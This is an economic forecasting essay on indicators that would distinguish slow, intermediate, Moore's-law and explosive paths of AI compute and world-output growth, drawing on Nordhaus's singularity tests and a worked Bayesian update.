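Past data are consistent with very different futures, so telling them apart will take new observations. Four paths cover the main possibilities. On three of them, world output never grows explosively, and the paths differ in whether new compute grows after the boom by about 3% a year, at the Moore's law rate or faster, or at a rate in between. On the fourth, the explosive path, growth in world output passes 30% a year by about 2040. A later explosion would look like one of the other three paths until a few years before it began.

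The table shows roughly what each path implies. The values are judgements based on the limits to spending, hardware and supply, not published forecasts.

| Indicator | Year | Return to about 3% | Intermediate | Moore's law rate or above | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five largest buyers (share of US GDP) | 2028 | 1.5–3% | 3–4% | 3–5% | 4–10% |
| | 2030 | 1–2% | 2–4% | 3–7% | 8–15% |
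| | 2035 | about 1% | 2–5% | 3–10% | above 15% |
| Yearly growth in price-performance over the last two chip generations | 2028 | 25–40% | 30–45% | 40–55% | 40–60% |
| | 2030 | 10–20% | 20–35% | 30–50% | 45–70% |
| | 2035 | below 5% | 10–35% | above 30% | above 50% |
| EUV machines shipped in the year | 2028 | 80–110 | 100–115 | 110–120 | 110–125 |
| | 2030 | 40–70 | 80–130 | 110–170 | 150–250 |
| | 2035 | 30–60 | 60–150 | 100–300 | above 300 |
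| Yearly AI revenue per gigawatt of running chips | 2028 | below $8 billion | $8–15 billion | $10–20 billion | $15–30 billion |
| | 2030 | below $10 billion | $10–15 billion | $12–20 billion | above $25 billion |
| | 2035 | $10–15 billion | $10–15 billion | $12–20 billion | above $25 billion |
| Growth in world output | 2028 | 2–3.5% | 3–4% | 3–4% | 3–5% |
| | 2030 | 2–3% | 3–4% | 3–4.5% | 4–7% |
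| | 2035 | 2–3% | 3–5% | 3–6% | 10–20% |

The revenue rows use gigawatts because revenue per H100-equivalent is misleading. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts its capacity at the end of those years at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts. Annualised revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, while revenue per H100-equivalent fell from about $19,000 to $12,000 only because newer chips do more work per watt.

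In an interview quoted by Tunguz, Patel puts the cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt per year. He says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, but that figure appears to count only the capacity that serves customers, whereas OpenAI's $10 million also covers training. Revenue has to cover costs in the long run on every path, so by 2035 revenue per megawatt mainly distinguishes the explosive path from the others, because on that path AI does work worth far more than the chips and electricity it uses.

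### Strong and weak evidence

An observation is strong evidence for one path over another if it is much more likely on that path. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds between the paths. An observation with an 80% chance on one path and a 20% chance on another quadruples the odds of the first path relative to the second. Even a dramatic observation leaves the odds unchanged if it has a 90% chance on both paths.

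Fast growth in 2027 would be weak evidence because nearly every path includes it, but a slowdown that early would be much more informative. UBS expects the big technology companies' AI investment to exceed $1 trillion that year, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*. ASML has nearly sold out its EUV machines for 2027, and most new orders are for 2028, as Sterling reports in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. Suppose new compute has a 97% chance of growing by more than 41% in 2027 on the Moore's law path and a 90% chance on the slow path. Growth above 41% would then multiply the odds of the Moore's law path over the slow path by only 1.08, while lower growth would multiply the odds of the slow path by more than three (10% against 3%).

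Forecasts of a plateau are weak evidence too. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that the largest cloud companies will spend $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the plateau at roughly 3% of US GDP. But according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, analysts have raised their 2027 estimates for the five companies by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%. If they raised the 2030 figure by even the usual 33%, spending would reach about $1.6 trillion instead of levelling off.

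Some forecasts for 2028 are much higher. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites a forecast from an August 2026 interview that spending on computing equipment will exceed $2 trillion in 2028, or $3–4 trillion with buildings and power, which is about 8–11% of US GDP. Spending that high would count against the slow and intermediate paths, but a bubble could also produce it for a year or two.

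Capacity plans are less reliable than shipments. In 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but the figures in Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* imply that it sold about 44 in 2025. Shipment counts, however, leave out improvements to machines already in use. ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, well above its forecast, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

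Spending growth also needs to be measured within a single series. UBS puts AI-related spending by big technology companies at just over $600 billion in 2026, while Vanguard puts the largest cloud companies' total capital expenditure at $777 billion. Switching from the first series to the second would show growth of nearly 30% even if spending had not changed.

Faster growth in world output during the construction boom is weak evidence of an AI-driven acceleration, because building data centres counts as output. UBS estimates that AI infrastructure added around 0.75 percentage points to US growth in the first half of 2026. That contribution disappears once spending levels off, even at a record high. Faster growth would be better evidence if it continued after the boom.

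### Why a bad year may mislead

A sharp fall in spending could make the intermediate path look like the slow one. Apollo's Torsten Slok calculates that AI spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of US GDP a year and warns that it could fall just as fast, according to *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* (Asianet Newsable).

Suppose spending drops from 3.1% to 2.25% of GDP in one year while the economy grows by 3%, so that spending itself falls by about 25%. If price-performance improves by 30%, new compute shrinks by about 3% (0.75 × 1.3 ≈ 0.97). If spending grows with the economy again the following year, new compute grows by 34%. Hardware improves at the same rate in both years, but only the second year shows how fast compute would grow in the long run.

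A slump can also last longer than a year. Like telecom spending after 2000, US housing investment took almost three years to halve, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008. Two or three bad years for AI spending would not rule out the intermediate path.

### Price-performance after spending levels off

The best evidence for or against the intermediate path will come after spending stops growing faster than the economy. During the boom, the effect of hardware progress is hard to see, because spending in 2026 was growing fast enough to keep compute growth above the Moore's law rate even without better hardware. Once spending grows by only 3% a year, compute will stay on the intermediate path if price-performance improves more than slightly but by less than 37% a year.

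A useful measurement has to cover at least two chip generations. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of chips bought each year rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. A forecaster with only the first figure would choose the intermediate path, and one with only the second might choose the explosive one. Nvidia has lately introduced a new generation about every two years, so if spending levels off in 2028, the first reliable measurement will come around 2032.

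Changes in profit margins could distort even that measurement. Epoch AI assumes that the average price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, this raised the chip's performance per dollar by about 25%, although the chip had not changed. Weak sales would probably lead to bigger discounts, so price-performance could keep improving even as engineering progress slowed.

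Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage could hold back price-performance for a few years without changing its long-run trend. Data on chip makers' margins and component costs would help separate temporary price effects from better engineering. Cuts to chip makers' research budgets could be an earlier sign of slower progress.

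Compute could grow faster than Moore's law even if AI revenue growth slowed. Epoch AI describes a plausible slowdown in which the leading laboratories' revenue goes from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50%, and eventually by 20–30%. If spending grew by 25% a year along with revenue, or about 22% after inflation, and price-performance improved by 25% a year, new compute would still grow by about 53% a year. Spending growth would have to fall below 13% after inflation for compute to grow more slowly than Moore's law.

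Price-performance is less useful for telling the Moore's law path from the explosive one, because hardware improves quickly on both. Better evidence is spending that keeps rising as a share of GDP, together with faster growth in world output.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for economic statistics that would change if computers were about to speed up growth dramatically. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which includes computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with the other when their relative prices change.

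If the elasticity is above 1, companies spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital as it gets cheaper. Because the economy can produce more of this capital but not more workers, growth accelerates as production relies more on capital. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of labour limits growth, and cheaper computers eventually make almost no difference.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Growth becomes very fast after about 70 years. It exceeds 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes about 80%.

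The tests below come from Nordhaus (2017), a revised version of the paper, with US data up to between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Why accelerating growth would affect it | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | Capital can take over production only if the elasticity is above 1 | Ambiguous: about 1 |
| Productivity growth | Output rises faster than the labour and capital used | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
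| Capital's share of income | It approaches 100% as machines replace labour | Positive: up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Information capital accumulates faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio was falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It approaches 100% as other capital becomes less important | Positive: rising, though computers' own share had fallen |
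| Productivity growth outside information technology | Gains that official statistics miss in computing would appear in the industries that use it | Negative: no broad acceleration |

The 2015 version tested capital prices and wages instead of the elasticity and the hidden gains. The price of capital relative to labour should fall at an increasing rate, but its decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012. Wages should also grow faster, because each worker has more and better capital, but growth in real pay slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year.

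Nordhaus considered the two positive tests especially useful because they compare amounts of money, so they hardly depend on how well statisticians measure prices. But both shares were rising slowly. He projected that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Capital's share was 47% of US business output in the third quarter of 2026. At his trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the record low in workers' share has barely changed the projected date.

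These results are evidence mainly against one route to explosive growth. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. AI could instead raise growth by speeding up research, and some of the tests might then show it late. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, say that Nordhaus used a fairly short run of data and made strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. One of them still accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity.

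### The same measures in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates several of these measures every month. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital. It leaves out the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because regular estimates are hard to get. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which might rise while companies build machines but fall once each machine produces more. The lab adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

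The lab uses data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator would normally vary around its 2010 level. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

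If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, we would expect about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones among the 12. The actual counts are higher, but they make the case for explosive growth look stronger than it is. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business capital made up of software and research, and both were rising long before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of such a trend as evidence, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the four paths because both shares could keep rising slowly on any of them.

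Measures of output and productivity growth, which would have to rise on the explosive path, were all rated neutral. The rating for real interest rates moved from neutral in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version to mild in July. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up, but heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

Early productivity figures are also unreliable. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that US productivity rose roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average annual growth of the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). He warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%.

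Companies' investment decisions are another indirect source of evidence. Wachter and Wachter (2026) use them in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* to infer expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Investors could hold this expectation without thinking that growth near 7% is likely, because an 85% chance of 3% growth and a 15% chance of 30% growth also average about 7%. Heavy investment can therefore be a bet on a small chance of explosive growth.

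### A worked update

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much one observation should change the probability of each path. Suppose price-performance improves by an average of less than 20% a year from 2028 to 2032. For each path, the forecaster multiplies its prior probability (their estimate before the observation) by the chance of seeing such slow improvement if that path is the actual one. Dividing the result by the sum of these products over all four paths gives the path's updated probability. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

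The table assumes that the underlying rate of improvement in those years is 5% a year on the slow path, 25% on the intermediate path, 45% on the Moore's law path and 60% on the explosive path. With the volatility used earlier for chip prices, a four-year average has a standard error of about 0.16 a year in natural logarithms. On the intermediate path, 20% growth is 0.25 standard errors below the underlying rate ((0.182 − 0.223) / 0.162), so the average has a 40% chance of being below 20%. The same calculation gives the other chances in the table.

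| Path | Prior probability | Chance of the observation | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to about 3% | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 25% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 40% | 0.200 | 63% |
| Moore's law rate or above | 30% | 12% | 0.036 | 11% |
| Explosive | 10% | 4% | 0.004 | 1% |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.320 | 100% |

The intermediate path becomes more likely, but the slow path gains more in proportion, from 10% to 25%. Forecasters who start from different priors reach different conclusions:

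| Path | Expects fast growth: before | After | Equal priors: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to about 3% | 5% | 22% | 25% | 59% |
| Intermediate | 20% | 43% | 25% | 29% |
| Moore's law rate or above | 45% | 29% | 25% | 9% |
| Explosive | 30% | 6% | 25% | 3% |

The forecaster who expected fast growth now considers the intermediate path most likely, while the one with equal priors favours the slow path. Both used the same likelihood ratios. The observation is a little more than three times as likely on the intermediate path as on the Moore's law path, and twice as likely on the slow path as on the intermediate one.

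The exact figure would be more informative than knowing only that it was below 20%. A result between 10% and 20% would be about equally likely on the slow path (18%) and the intermediate path (19%). A result below 10% would favour the slow path by nearly three to one.

Adding other indicators would help less than it seems, because spending, EUV orders and AI revenue all rise and fall with the same boom. A forecaster who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would count the same slump three times.
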